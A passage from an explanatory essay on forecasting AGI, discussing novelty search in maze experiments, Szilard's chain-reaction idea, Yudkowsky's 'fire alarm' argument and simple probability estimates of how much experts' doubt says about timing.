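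On a moderately difficult maze, both versions always succeeded, but novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while the version that rewarded closeness to the exit needed 56,334. On a harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, rewarding closeness succeeded in 3, and choosing robots at random succeeded in 4. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), by other researchers, reported a similar gap on a very hard maze, which novelty search solved in 85 of 100 runs and rewarding closeness never solved.

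Novelty search did so well partly because walls enclosed the maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, it succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by wandering off in another direction. The version that aimed at the exit succeeded in 2 of 100. The space of possible AI designs is also unbounded, so a laboratory that only tried new things might keep finding new designs without ever reaching AGI.

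The hard maze was deceptive because the program measured closeness in a straight line, through the walls. Had it measured the distance along the corridors, every reward would have led it the right way. AGI research faces the same question about whether a falling loss is a reliable measure of progress, like the distance along the corridors, or a misleading one, like the distance through the walls. The abilities that have come with falling loss suggest it has been a fairly good guide so far. Stanley and Lehman can point out that the big networks depended on graphics processors designed for video games and a transformer designed for translation. Nobody who insisted on visible progress towards AGI in 1995 would have funded better game graphics. This is strong evidence about how the field got here, but we can't infer from it whether AGI is now one modest step away or still needs several unlikely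 stepping stones.

If it does need them, AI might help to collect them, though one early test was discouraging. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's users with AI models. The models produced a less varied collection than the users had and moved in smaller steps. One human line of images went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. The models reached a car by way of a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament.

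### What experts' ignorance shows

People often infer that AGI must be far off because nobody knows how to build it. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, made a similar inference about atomic power. He told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, which was to fire particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, and the few hits released less energy than the whole process used.

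Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and was annoyed. By his own later account, he was waiting at a traffic light soon afterwards when he saw a way round the problem. If an atom struck by one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the number of atoms splitting would double at each step. After 80 doublings, about 10²⁴ atoms would be splitting, as many as there are in half a kilogram of uranium.

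Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction without knowing which element could sustain one. He tested the wrong materials for years, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, to withdraw it. That same week, Hahn and Strassmann were preparing to publish the experiment that revealed fission. They had not been looking for a chain reaction, which fits Stanley and Lehman's view of how discoveries happen. Neither Rutherford's confidence nor Szilard's despair was a reliable sign of how close the discovery was.

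Eliezer Yudkowsky collected such cases in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he ran one in 1942. Yudkowsky argues that people who don't see how to do something feel much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. Outsiders find it even harder to tell, because they don't know what the leading team knows.

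The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" refers to a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a form. Students on their own usually reported it. Groups of three mostly did not, apparently because each student saw the others staying calm. Yudkowsky expects AI experts to reassure one another in the same way. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one said that no system would score 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are questions such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The forecast was narrowly correct. The best systems scored about 70% in early 2019 and passed 90% later that year.

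Yudkowsky chose cases in which the doubters were soon proved wrong. One could just as easily list people who confidently expected a breakthrough too soon, such as Bhabha on fusion. Yudkowsky's examples therefore support the narrow claim that experts' failure to see a way is weak evidence about timing, but they don't show that breakthroughs usually come early.

A calculation shows how weak it can be. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a discovery will come within five years. Suppose also that experts say they see no way to do it 90% of the time when it is that close, and 98% of the time when it is further off. If the experts now say this, the chance becomes

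(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.98) = 19%.

The experts' doubt has changed the probability by only one percentage point. Their opinion would be much stronger evidence about whether AGI will arrive next month, because a team that close would normally have results to show.

A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay compares the wait for a discovery to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows 1. The expected wait is always 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. The 1 has a 23% chance of coming up within five rolls and a 13% chance of taking more than 40, so neither outcome should surprise someone who knows only the average.

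Nobody knows how likely any one attempt at AGI is to succeed, so a long run of failures is some evidence that the chance is low. The strength of that evidence depends on what counts as an attempt. After a long run of failures, Laplace's rule gives roughly an even chance of success within as many further attempts as people have already made. If each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956 counts as one attempt, the rule gives an even chance of AGI within about 70 more years. But if attempts are measured by research effort, and that effort doubles every two years, the next two years will contain as much effort as all previous years combined, so the rule gives an even chance within two years.
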